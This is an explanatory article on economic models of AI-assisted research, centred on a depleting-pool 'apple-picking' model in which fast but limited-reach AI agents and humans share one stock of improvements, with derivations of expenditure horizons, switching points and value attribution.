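# Economic models of research in which AI agents and humans draw on one pool of improvements

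## A common stock of improvements that runs down as it is used

Economists model research as production, with hours and money as inputs and discoveries as outputs. In recent years, research has gained a new input, AI agents, meaning AI systems that search for improvements by running experiments without human direction. People and agents often work on the same problem, such as making a piece of software run faster, and once one of them finds an improvement, it is no longer available for the other to find. Economists use models of this situation to study how quickly the remaining improvements run out, how much human work agents can replace, and how far agents can improve on the best human result.

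Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on his own code for this kind of training, which he had already tuned by hand. Over roughly two days the agent tried some 700 changes, testing each with a training run of about five minutes on a single chip, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). It kept about 20 changes, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. These were small changes, such as new values for constants in the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training), but Karpathy said that he had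 missed them.

Karpathy, or anyone else with the code and some patience, could have found those 20 changes before the agent did. The *pool* is the stock of improvements to a given problem that can be found, whether by people or by agents. The *remaining share* is the fraction of the pool that neither people nor agents have found yet. It starts at 1 and falls with each discovery. The *human state of the art* is the best result that people reached before anyone put agents to work on the problem. In this case, it is roughly the code as Karpathy had tuned it.

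The supply of first discoveries runs down as searchers make them, but using an idea does not use it up. Economists usually stress the second point. Jones (2004) explains in *Growth and Ideas* that ideas are nonrival, so ten factories can use one chip design at the same time without any of them having less of it. The same is true of training tricks. Everyone can use a better optimizer setting at once, but only one searcher can add it to the stock of known tricks.

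Nobody can directly count the improvements in the pool. The factor of 700 measures the progress people have made so far, but the total possible progress is unknown. The models therefore start with an assumption about how searching works and derive the rest from it.

### How the pool runs down

Start with a single searcher who spends money steadily. Suppose that each small unit of expenditure turns up the same proportion, r, of whatever is left. This is what one would expect if the searcher tries ideas at a constant pace and every unfound improvement has the same small chance of turning up in each trial: with half the pool gone, half as many trials succeed. Write s for the remaining share and x for the amount spent so far. A little more spending lowers s at the rate

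ds/dx = −r·s

and, since s is 1 before anyone has spent anything, the solution is

s = e^(−rx).

Dividing the expenditure x into n equal steps gives the same result without calculus. Each step leaves about 1 − rx/n of what the previous step left, so the share remaining after n steps is about (1 − rx/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rx) as n grows.

The number r is the searcher's *find rate*, and it is a rate for small units. If r is 0.05, one unit of spending finds 4.9% of the remaining pool, which is close to r itself. If r is 1, one unit finds 63% and not 100%, because the pool is already running down while the searcher spends the unit. With r = 1 the first three units go like this:

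| Units spent | Remaining share | Found with the latest unit (share of the whole pool) | Found with the latest unit (share of what was left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 23.3% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 8.6% | 63.2% |

The absolute gains shrink fast, with the third unit of effort finding about a seventh as much as the first. But each unit finds the same proportion of what remains, however much people have already found. Cunningham and Shetty show this by plotting the logarithm of what remains against human effort, which gives a straight line of slope −r. Such a searcher never exhausts the pool. Finding 99% of it takes 4.6 units and finding 99.9% takes 6.9, because each tenfold reduction in what remains takes another 2.3 units.

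### Returns, elasticity, substitutes and complements

The *average return* on research is everything found divided by everything spent, and the *marginal return* is what the next small unit of spending brings in. A tester who finds ten bugs on Monday and two on Tuesday has an average return of six bugs a day, but the marginal return of the second day is two. In the depleting pool, the marginal return after spending x is r·e^(−rx) and the average return is (1 − e^(−rx))/x. With r = 1, after two units the average return is 43% of the pool per unit, while the marginal return has dropped to 13.5%. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a third unit needs the marginal return. A headline figure calculated by dividing an agent's total gain by its total cost is the average return, which overstates what the agent would find with further spending.

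An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output for a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more research hours bring 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to hours is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues note that the elasticity is the slope of the curve on a graph with logarithmic axes. For a power function such as X^a, it is always a. It also equals the marginal return divided by the average return. For the searcher in the table, the elasticity of total finds to spending is 0.58 after one unit, 0.31 after two and 0.16 after three. The last column stays at 63% because it compares each gain with what is left to find, while the elasticity compares the gain with what the searcher already has.

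Two inputs are *substitutes* if they can replace each other, like butter and margarine. They are *complements* if each is worth more when there is more of the other, like cars and petrol. Searchers who share a pool are substitutes. Suppose two people with the same skills and a find rate of 1 each spend one unit. Each alone would find 63% of the pool, but together they find 86% rather than 126%, because they find many of the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty treat humans and agents as substitutes in this way for the easier gains.

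Research inputs can also be complements. A laboratory with a hundred researchers and no chips cannot test anything, and extra chips are worth more to it than to a laboratory with two researchers. When inputs are strong complements, the scarce one becomes a bottleneck, so adding more of the plentiful one achieves little.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The thought that discoveries use up the easy discoveries is much older than AI agents. Its standard form in economics goes back to Jones (1995), who was arguing against an earlier generation of growth models. Those models had "scale effects": put more people into research and the economy grows faster. Industrialised countries had put many more people into research and their growth had not sped up. Jones therefore changed the equation for how research produces ideas. In the notation of his later account, the new ideas that arrive per year,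 Ȧ, are

Ȧ = ν·L·A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas found so far, and ν is a constant. Everything turns on φ, which governs how past discoveries affect present ones. If φ is above zero, each researcher finds more new ideas as the stock grows, because past ideas are tools; Jones calls this standing on shoulders. If φ is below zero, each researcher finds fewer. His image for that is a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each fish is harder to catch than the one before, and economists call the effect "fishing out".

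Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

Ȧ/A = ν·L / A^(1−φ).

As long as φ is below 1, the denominator, A^(1−φ), grows with every discovery, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers, L, rises as fast as A^(1−φ). If L grows at n percent a year, ideas eventually grow at n/(1−φ) percent a year. With φ at 0.5 and 2% more researchers each year, that is 4% a year. Once the number of researchers stops growing, the growth of ideas fades toward zero. This is why long-run growth in the 1995 paper depends on population growth.

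The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which splits growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each. Across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. The paper's leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than 6% of what one contributed then.

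This large fall in research productivity is weaker evidence that past discoveries make new ones harder to find than it first appears. Research productivity in this sense falls whenever φ is below 1, and a value between 0 and 1 still means that past discoveries help researchers make new ones. As a rough example, if chip density doubled about every two years for forty years, it rose about a millionfold. For an 18-fold rise in researchers to have just kept the growth rate steady, A^(1−φ) must have risen 18-fold over the same period, which puts 1−φ at about 0.2 and φ at about 0.8. On these numbers, chip designers added more components per person each year in absolute terms, even though raising density by a fixed percentage became harder.

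Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and his co-authors, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in the specification they adopt, but questions why that specification should be the benchmark. For the cost of training a model, measuring improvements in percentages is reasonable, because a laboratory with a fixed budget can do about 11% more training after a 10% cut in cost, whether the cut comes early or late. In other fields the choice is less obvious. The meaning of "fishing out" has also changed. Cunningham and Shetty write Jones's growth rate with a factor A^(−β), where β is 1−φ, and call that whole factor fishing out, so their use of the term covers cases that Jones would have classed as standing on shoulders.

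The two descriptions of research can be made to agree. Added up over time from a small starting stock, Jones's equation makes A roughly proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power 1/β. In the pool model, cumulative effort (rx) is equal to the logarithm of 1/s, where s is again the remaining share. So Cunningham and Shetty define the stock of ideas as

A = [ln(1/s)]^(1/β)

and human effort then has a constant elasticity of 1/β, as it does in Jones. This conversion has a consequence that is easy to miss. With β = 1, going from 37% of the pool remaining to 14% adds exactly as much to A as going from 5% to 2%. The last scraps of the pool count for a great deal, and A can grow without limit although the pool is finite. Cunningham and Shetty chose the conversion so that the two models would match, so the match is no evidence for either of them.

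### What a single number leaves out

Jones's equation uses one number, A, to represent everything researchers have found so far. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI by using A for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. On their simplest measure, the time to reach GPT-2's level, A rose from 1 in 2019 to 700 in 2026.

A problem might have 100 possible improvements, all worth the same, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. An easy one might be a better value for a constant. A hard one might be a new kind of optimizer, like Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible. One team finds 50 of the easy improvements. A second team finds 20 easy ones and 30 hard ones. Both have made 50 improvements, so their code is equally fast and A is the same for both. If they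 have equal numbers of researchers, Jones's equation gives the same forecast for both. But the first team has 10 easy improvements left and the second has 40, so an agent that is good at adjusting constants and bad at inventing optimizers would help the second team far more.

Karpathy's code seems to have been a mild case of the second kind. It was already well tuned, but an agent still found about 20 small improvements in two days. Measuring the code's efficiency beforehand could not have shown that these improvements remained.

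A single number can describe the remaining stock if every searcher is equally likely to find any of the remaining improvements, because it then doesn't matter which ones are left. The expression e^(−rx) assumes this. One number may also be enough if searchers differ little and find the gains in much the same order, easy ones first, because the same total then always means that the same improvements are left. Human researchers working on one problem perhaps come close to this. Agents differ because they search quickly but find only some kinds of improvement, so Cunningham and Shetty replace the single number with two, one for the remaining gains that an agent can find and one for those that it can't.

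## Agents that search fast but reach only part of the pool

Cunningham and Shetty of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, picture the pool as an apple tree. Each apple is one improvement, and its height determines whether an agent can find it. High apples are worth as much as low ones. A person can reach every branch, while a robot, which stands for the agent, costs less to run but can reach only the lower ones. In their drawing, the person and the robot have each picked four apples, but their trees look very different because the robot took all of its apples from low branches.

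The agent's *reach*, written λ, is the share of the pool that it can find at all. In the general version of the model, λ is the robot's height, and a function F(λ) gives the share of apples below that height. If the apples are spread evenly over the tree's height, the two numbers are equal, so λ can stand for the share.

### The equation

The unfound improvements are divided into a low part, L, which the agent can reach, and a high part, H, which it can't. Before anyone has searched, L is λ and H is 1 − λ. The amounts of money spent on human effort and on the agent are x_H and x_A, and their find rates are r_H and r_A. A small unit of human spending removes the proportion r_H of both L and H. A small unit of agent spending removes the proportion r_A of L and none of H. The model assumes that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate, and some of the results below depend on this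 assumption.

Each part then runs down just as the pool of a single searcher does, except that the low part has two searchers at work on it:

L = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A)

H = (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The exponents add up in the low part because the model assumes that the human and the agent search independently. If the human alone would leave half of the low apples and the agent alone would leave a tenth, together they leave a twentieth. The remaining share, s, is the sum of the two parts:

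s = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

This is the core equation of the apple-picking model. The first term is the low apples that neither searcher has found. The second is the high apples that the human hasn't found, and agent spending does not appear in it.

Since e^(−r_H·x_H) occurs in both terms, the equation has a more convenient form:

s = e^(−r_H·x_H) · [1 − λ + λ·e^(−r_A·x_A)]

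Human spending multiplies the remaining share by the factor in front, and agent spending multiplies it by the bracket, which falls from 1 towards a floor of 1 − λ. The final result is the same whether the agent works before or after the humans.

### A fast start, then a plateau

Take λ = 0.5, r_H = 1 and r_A = 10. The agent can find half of the pool, and it gets through that half ten times as fast per dollar as a human does. These numbers are only an illustration. Starting from an untouched problem, with either the human or the agent working alone, the remaining share goes like this:

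| Units spent | Remaining after human work alone | Remaining after agent work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 68.4% |
| 0.2 | 81.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 50.0% |

The agent searches ten times as fast as the human but can reach only half of the pool, so at first it finds improvements five times as fast. Its initial return is λ·r_A = 5, against r_H = 1 for the human. After 0.2 units the agent has found 43% of the pool and the human 18%. By then the agent has found most of what it can reach, and more spending soon adds almost nothing. The level at which it stops, here 0.5, is its *plateau*, while the slower human continues to find improvements.

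The two curves cross where

e^(−x) = 0.5 + 0.5·e^(−10x).

Near the crossing the last term is about 0.0005, so x is very close to ln 2, or 0.693 (the exact solution is 0.692). This budget, at which a human and an agent make equal progress from the same starting point, is the *expenditure horizon*. For anyone who must choose one or the other, the agent is the better buy below this budget and the human is the better buy above it. Cunningham and Shetty call this pattern the tortoise and the hare.

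A fast agent with partial reach leads the human at the start only if its reach times its find rate, λ·r_A, is greater than the human's find rate, r_H. For example, if the human's find rate is 1, an agent with a find rate of 10 but a reach of 5% has an initial return of 0.5, half the human's. It is behind from the first dollar and never catches up, so its expenditure horizon is zero.

### Running the agent twice

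Suppose a laboratory spends 0.69 units on the agent and gets as much progress as it would have got from a human for the same money. It seems natural to spend the same again and expect twice the progress. The equation gives these results for two efforts of 0.69 units each:

| First effort | Second effort | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 25% |
| Agent | Human | 25% |
| Agent | Agent | 50% |

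The second agent run finds about 0.05% of the pool, while a human effort in its place finds 25%. Cunningham and Shetty say that if an agent's run is worth a week of a professional's work, running it twice does not give two weeks' worth. Running several copies side by side doesn't help either, because in the model ten copies with one unit each are the same as one agent with ten units. Different copies may find different low apples by luck, but none of them can reach the high ones.

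An agent's measured ability therefore depends on whether other agents have already worked on the problem. In the example, suppose that someone has spent 0.2 units on an agent before the test begins. The agent under test can then reach only 12% of the remaining pool. It still beats the human at first, with a return of 1.19 against 1 (as a proportion of what is left), but the curves cross after 0.04 units instead of 0.69. The agent's expenditure horizon has fallen by 94%, although the agent itself has not changed.

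Earlier human work does not shorten the agent's horizon. It multiplies the human's curve and the agent's curve by the same factor, so they still cross at the same budget. This result depends heavily on humans having picked evenly over the whole tree. If they had mostly picked low apples, their work would have shortened the agent's horizon too.

### How far agents can go beyond the human state of the art

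Suppose humans have already spent an amount h, so the remaining share at the human state of the art is e^(−r_H·h). Now let agent spending grow without limit. The bracket in the equation falls to 1 − λ, and the remaining share becomes

s = (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·h).

The agent has removed the share λ of whatever the humans left. This holds for any h, whether people have worked on the problem for a week or ten years. It follows from the equation by algebra, so it is only as reliable as the equation.

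One can also express the advance as human labour. Let y be the extra human spending that would have achieved the same thing. Then e^(−r_H·y) must equal 1 − λ, which gives

y = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / r_H.

This too is algebra and not a measurement. With r_H = 1, the most that any amount of agent spending can be worth is:

| Reach (λ) | Equivalent human spending, in units |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.29 |
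| 50% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 99% | 4.61 |

The agent's find rate, r_A, does not appear in the formula, so making the agent ten times cheaper brings it to its limit sooner but does not change the limit. Increases in reach matter more the closer reach is to 100%. Going from 90% to 99% adds as much as going from 0% to 90%, because each cuts what the agent can't find to a tenth of what it was, and at 100% there is no limit.

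The human find rate appears in the denominator, so an agent's whole contribution is worth less human time on problems where people make fast progress. The expenditure horizon is always below y. The difference is negligible with r_A = 10 (0.692 against 0.693), but with r_A = 3 the horizon is 0.48 while y is still 0.69. In that case the agent never matches 0.69 units of human work for the same money. It reaches that level only if spending on it continues past the point where the same money would achieve more if spent on human work.

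The same limit has a simple meaning in Jones's model of research. When Cunningham and Shetty put the remaining share from the equation into their conversion between the two models, cumulative research effort becomes

ln(1/s) = r_H·x_H + ln(1/[1 − λ + λ·e^(−r_A·x_A)]).

The last term is the agent's contribution, and it can't exceed ln(1/(1 − λ)). An agent therefore adds at most a fixed amount to the research that humans have done. With β = 1, where A is proportional to cumulative effort, an agent with a reach of 50% can raise A by at most 7% after ten units of human work and by 0.7% after a hundred. The later model by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't separate the gains within the agent's reach from the rest, so agents in that model have no such limit.

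### Starting from scratch and starting from the best human result

Suppose humans have spent two units on the problem in the example, which leaves 13.5% of the pool. An agent that starts from the original code gets the remainder down to 50% and no further, whatever its budget. If the same agent starts from the humans' code, it gets the remainder down to 6.8%, which is better than any human result so far.

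Two units of human work remove 86.5% of the low apples and the same share of the high ones, leaving 6.8% of the original pool in each part. The agent can then clear the remaining low apples. If it starts from scratch, it can also clear the low apples, but all of the high ones remain. An agent working from scratch can beat the human state of the art only if humans have spent less than y (0.69 units here) on the problem.

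When the agent starts later, the final result is better but the agent has less left to find. After one unit of human work it can find 18.4% of the original pool, and after three units only 2.5%. Cunningham and Shetty suggest treating these cases as an agent starting at different points in the history of an algorithm such as the NanoGPT code. An experiment that asks an agent to repeat years of human progress from old code is therefore a poor guide to whether it can improve the current record, because an agent that fails badly at the first task might still manage the second.

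What happens to the humans afterwards? Taking logarithms of the equation gives

ln s = −r_H·x_H + ln[1 − λ + λ·e^(−r_A·x_A)].

On the logarithmic graph, agent work in the example lowers the straight line of human progress by up to 0.69 without changing its slope. The next unit of human work still finds 63% of what remains, as it would have without the agent. People who use the agent and then continue by hand stay a constant 0.69 units of human work ahead of people who never used it.

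Suppose a person finds a constant fraction of the remaining improvements each week. Once the agent has removed half of what was left, the person's next week of work turns up half as many improvements as it otherwise would have. Counting discoveries will therefore make human researchers seem less productive, while measuring progress as a percentage reduction in the remaining gap will not.

The overlap also makes it hard to divide the credit. With 0.69 units spent on each, the human and the agent would each have found about 50% of the pool alone, but together they find 75%, so each could truthfully claim credit for two thirds of the total they found.

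### What λ is in practice

Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever is easy for the agent. This definition is convenient but makes the model hard to test, because one can always explain a stall by saying the agent has come to the end of its reach, or continued progress by saying its reach was greater than people thought. For one agent on one problem, the two free parameters, λ and r_A, will fit almost any curve that rises quickly and then levels off, so a good fit is very weak evidence for the model.

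Even a perfect fit would not give the value of λ, the share of the pool that the agent can find. A stalled run shows how much the agent found, but nobody can count the whole pool. Researchers can more directly estimate y, the amount of human labour that the agent's finds are worth. This amount depends on both λ and r_H.

The post gives two estimates of how much agents can improve frontier algorithms. In the introduction, Cunningham and Shetty write that agents as of March 2026 seem able to find optimisations worth "about 1 week" of professional labour. A footnote there quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who tentatively judged that an AI had made between a few days and a bit over a week of progress on one task. Later, Cunningham and Shetty put the figure at around a month, in what they call "a very loose reading of the evidence". They don't explain the difference.

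Under the equation these figures correspond to very different values of λ, depending on how fast people work through the pool:

| Share of the remaining pool that a week of human work finds | λ if the agent is worth one week | λ if the agent is worth four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |

If an agent is worth one week of one person's work, the λ of 0.5 in the worked example would require a single person to find half of all remaining improvements every week. This is implausible for an algorithm that many people have tuned for years. For such problems, the table suggests a small λ, perhaps a few percent, even if the higher of the two estimates is right.

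λ is also not a property of the agent alone. In some sketches that they call "very heuristic", Cunningham and Shetty draw pre-training (the main and most expensive stage of training a model) as a tree with most of its apples near the top. It is expensive to tell whether a change to pre-training will work at scale, so an agent can't simply try many changes and keep the good ones. They expect agents to do better at elicitation, which means getting more out of a finished model through better prompts and supporting software, since trying out ideas there is cheap. Behind this is a conjecture that agents are good at climbing the nearest hill and bad at finding distant, higher ones. The conjecture gives λ some content before any agent has run. If agents turned out to do better on pre-training than on elicitation, the conjecture would be in trouble, though one could still fit the equation to both.

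### What would count against the model

Several experiments can test the model if a single λ has to account for all of them. For example, researchers could start the same agent from the code of 2024, 2025 and 2026, all improved only by humans. Under the model, the agent's advance should be worth the same amount of human labour each time. If it is worth a month on the oldest code and a day on the newest, then either people have been making the improvements within the agent's reach first or some other assumption has failed.

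Another experiment is to run an agent until it stalls, let people work on the problem for a year, and then run the same agent again. In the model, the second run finds practically nothing, because human work only removes improvements from the pool. This is probably wrong, since human work can also add improvements for agents to find. The people who invented the Muon optimizer, for example, also created new constants for agents to adjust. Cunningham and Shetty accept that each human discovery makes room for agent discoveries and say that the model assumes this doesn't happen. If the effect were large enough for the second run to find about as much as the first, the idea of a fixed limit beyond the human state of the art would be of little use.

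One could also start a different agent of similar ability where the first one stalled. If a single scale of ability determines which improvements an agent can reach, the second agent should find nothing new. If it finds a lot, the two agents can reach different improvements, and a laboratory could find more by combining several agents than by using any one of them alone.

The most direct evidence against a ceiling would be an agent that keeps finding improvements as its budget grows. In the worked example, every further 0.23 units of agent spending cuts the distance to the plateau to a tenth, so further gains quickly become negligible. A curve that gains about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, over a wide range, does not fit a single λ and a single r_A.

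*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests for such limits. The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They called a model's score flat if, at the end of the budget range, it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models' scores went flat within the usual small budget. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. On the research-level problems of FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones, which generally kept improving up to larger budgets.

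These benchmarks consist of separate tasks with right answers, so they are not a shared pool in the sense of the apple-picking model. Still, they show how hard it is to establish a ceiling or to rule one out. A curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens might flatten at 500 million, and McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits and caps on the number of steps can produce an apparent plateau. The gain from repeated attempts also depends partly on the setup. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts by the same models added 25 points to the score with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and only 9 points without it. To test the apple-picking model fairly, researchers would have to fix the agent's software, tools and feedback in advance, and not attribute every later gain to a better setup raising λ.

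The evidence is more favorable on whether reach and speed are separate. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, and measured efficiency by the tokens it needed for tasks within reach. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, reach grew strongly while efficiency did not change significantly, though this is based on only 12 problems. We would expect these results if something like λ can rise while something like r_A stays the same.

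However, this analysis doesn't fully separate reach from speed. It counts a task that a model solves once in five attempts as out of reach. In the apple-picking model, the same task would be within reach but slow to find, because λ covers everything the agent could find, however long it searched. No finite experiment can fully distinguish tasks an agent would never solve from those it would solve very slowly.

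Whether an agent finds the high apples slowly or not at all matters more or less depending on the budget. Suppose that in the worked example the agent can find them at a rate of 0.05, a twentieth of the human rate. After one unit of spending, 47.6% of the pool remains instead of 50.0%, a difference that would be hard to notice in a noisy experiment. After ten units, 30.3% remains. With unlimited money the agent finds everything, so there is no longer a limit on how far it can go beyond the human state of the art. This would matter a great deal to a laboratory that had run out of people to hire but had plenty of money left for agents. It would matter little to one that could still hire, because past the easy gains a human still finds twenty times as much per dollar.

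## Dividing a budget between agents and humans

The expenditure horizon is useful to a buyer who must choose either an agent or a human. Most laboratories can pay for both, and they do best by spending each additional dollar on whichever would find more with it. If agents are worth using at all, this means spending on the agent first and then on humans. The *switching point* is the amount spent on the agent at which the next dollar would achieve as much if spent on a human.

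### Where to stop the agent

The remaining share in the apple-picking model is s = e^(−r_H·x_H) · [1 − λ + λ·e^(−r_A·x_A)]. A little more agent spending reduces it at the rate

λ·r_A·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A)

and a little more human spending reduces it at the rate

r_H·e^(−r_H·x_H) · [1 − λ + λ·e^(−r_A·x_A)].

These are the two marginal returns. When we set them equal, the factor e^(−r_H·x_H) cancels, which leaves

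λ·r_A·e^(−r_A·x_A) = r_H·(1 − λ) + r_H·λ·e^(−r_A·x_A).

Moving the last term to the left gives λ·(r_A − r_H)·e^(−r_A·x_A) = (1 − λ)·r_H. Solving for x_A gives the switching point that Cunningham and Shetty derive:

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H)].

The logarithm is positive only if λ·r_A is greater than r_H, which is the condition for the agent to lead at the start. If this condition fails, the laboratory should spend nothing on the agent. If it holds, the laboratory should fund the agent up to the switching point and spend any remaining budget on people.

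Human spending appeared only in the cancelled factor, so the switching point, like the expenditure horizon, doesn't depend on how much work people have already done. For example, two units of human work cut both initial returns to 13.5% of their former values, so the agent's is still five times the human's. This again assumes that people found easy and hard improvements at the same rate. If they started with the easy ones, and the agent can reach only 20% of what remains, the switching point in the example below falls from 0.22 units to 0.08.

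Earlier agent spending counts in full, whoever paid for it. If another laboratory has already spent 0.2 units on the same agent and published the resulting code, only 0.02 units are left to spend before the switch.

In the example with λ = 0.5, r_H = 1 and r_A = 10, the switching point is ln(9)/10, or about 0.22 units, and 55.6% of the pool is then left. A human working alone would have needed 0.59 units to get that far. The agent has therefore saved 0.37 units. The table shows how the saving changes with the amount spent on the agent, starting from an untouched problem:

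| Spent on the agent | Agent's marginal return | Human's marginal return | Human spending for the same result | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

The saving is largest at the switching point because each dollar spent on the agent replaces more than a dollar of human work before that point and less than a dollar after it. A small error in choosing when to switch loses little of the saving. Stopping at 0.3 instead of 0.22 gives up only 6% of it, but running the agent to 0.5 gives up half.

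A laboratory can follow the rule without knowing λ if it knows what the agent's latest spending found and what a person would have found for the same money. Comparing average returns instead would lead it to run the agent for too long. At the switching point, the agent has found 44% of the pool for 0.22 units, an average return of about 2, which is 3.6 times its marginal return. A laboratory that ran the agent until its average return fell to a human's would stop at the expenditure horizon, where the two averages are equal, and would lose the whole saving.

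### What the agent is worth

The saving of 0.37, not the horizon of 0.69, measures the agent's economic value. A laboratory that spends 0.69 units on the agent gets what a human would have delivered for the same amount, so it is no better off for having the agent. A laboratory that spends only 0.22 on the agent and the rest of its budget on people achieves more than it could have otherwise. With a total budget of 1, it makes as much progress as a laboratory without agents would make with 1.37.

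Above the switching point, this advantage is worth the same amount of money at any budget, but it yields fewer extra improvements as the budget grows. With a budget of 1, access to the agent lowers the share of the pool left unfound from 36.8% to 25.5%, a gain of 11.3 percentage points. With a budget of 3, it lowers the share from 5.0% to 3.4%. The relative reduction is 31% in both cases.

The horizon is easier to estimate, though, because finding where two noisy curves cross takes less data than comparing their slopes. The saving and the horizon also get closer as the agent gets faster. With r_A = 100, the saving is 0.64 and the horizon is 0.69.

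The saving measures value only if the laboratory can hire people at the assumed price. A laboratory with money but nobody to hire can't buy the 0.59 units of human work that the agent replaces. It should keep spending on the agent until the next improvement is worth less than it costs, which may be well past the switching point.

### Why the two contributions don't add up

With a budget of 1, the best split in the example is 0.22 for the agent and 0.78 for humans, and together they find 74.5% of the pool. Cunningham and Shetty measure each side's value as what it would find alone with its spending unchanged. This is λ(1 − e^(−r_A·x_A)) for the agent and 1 − e^(−r_H·x_H) for humans. In the example, these values are 44.4% and 54.2%, which sum to 98.6%.

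The excess of 24.1 points is the overlap, which this measure credits to both sides. The more common way to value contributors is to calculate what would be lost without them, which has the opposite error of crediting the overlap to neither side. Without the agent, people would still find 54.2%, so the loss is 20.4 points. Without people, the loss is 30.1 points. These losses sum to only 50.5 points.

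Neither measure asks where the money goes. A laboratory that gave up its agent would presumably spend the 0.22 units on people, who would then find 63.2% instead of 54.2%. This makes a third answer:

| Measure (budget of 1) | Agent | Human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found when working alone | 44.4% | 54.2% | 98.6% |
| Lost if it goes and its money stays unspent | 20.4% | 30.1% | 50.5% |
| Lost if it goes and its money goes to the other | 11.3% | 24.5% | 35.9% |

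The agent's contribution is 44%, 20% or 11% of the pool, depending on the question. The 11% figure, which is the cost saving expressed in improvements, is the right one for deciding whether to use agents at all. Splitting the overlap evenly gives 32.4% to the agent and 42.1% to people, which sums to 74.5%, but this is a convention for dividing credit, and laboratories can't use it to decide what to buy.

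### A small share of spending, a large share of value

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents that get 5% of a research budget don't necessarily contribute about 5% of the results. He starts from the claim that agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between. A little spending on agents then solves many problems, but further spending soon achieves little, so a firm stops paying for them early even if they have been very useful.

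His derivation takes a few lines. Let V = f(E) be the value that a firm gets from spending E on agents. The firm chooses E to make V − E as large as possible, so it stops where the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, or f′(E) = 1. The elasticity of the curve is f′(E)·E/V. At the chosen point, f′(E) is 1, so

elasticity = E/V.

Value per dollar is the inverse of the elasticity. If agents and people are each worth $1,000 to a firm, with elasticities of 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, the firm spends $100 on agents and $500 on people. Agents then account for half of the value but only a sixth of the spending.

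The post is an unfinished draft. Its example about laboratory spending breaks off mid-sentence, and the post introduces evidence but gives none. The starting claim therefore rests mostly on a general impression of what agents can do. It fits poorly with the hacking exercises that McFadyen and colleagues ran, where no model's score levelled off. Cunningham prefers a weaker claim, that agents have a lower elasticity than people at every level of spending, because researchers can test it without knowing what agents would do with enormous budgets. In the apple-picking model, the weaker claim follows from the agent's higher find rate alone. At 0.22 units, the agent's elasticity is 0.27 and the human's is 0.89.

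Cunningham also notes that he treats the two kinds of return as additive, so total output is F(L) + G(A), where L is human labour and A is agent labour. Agents are then worth the same however many people work alongside them. This is false for a shared pool if we measure output by counting improvements. In the example, the agent finds 44.4% of the pool alone but adds only 20.4% to what people find.

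The formula for a single curve still holds if V is the value the agent adds with human spending held fixed. If the laboratory has set its total budget at 1 because further spending wouldn't be worth the cost, the agent's elasticity of 0.27 correctly gives $3.60 of value per dollar. Setting V to the value of what the agent would find alone would overstate this figure by a factor of 2.2. But when each side's value is measured with the other's spending held fixed, the two values don't sum to the total, so each side's "share of value" has no clear meaning.

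Measuring progress by the human spending that would have achieved it restores additivity, because taking logarithms turns the two factors in the model's equation into a sum. With a budget of 1, people contribute the 0.78 units that the laboratory spends on them and the agent contributes the 0.59 units of human spending that it replaces, for a total of 1.37. The agent accounts for 22% of the spending and 43% of the progress. Cunningham's formula also holds on this measure, with an elasticity of 0.22/0.59, or 0.37.

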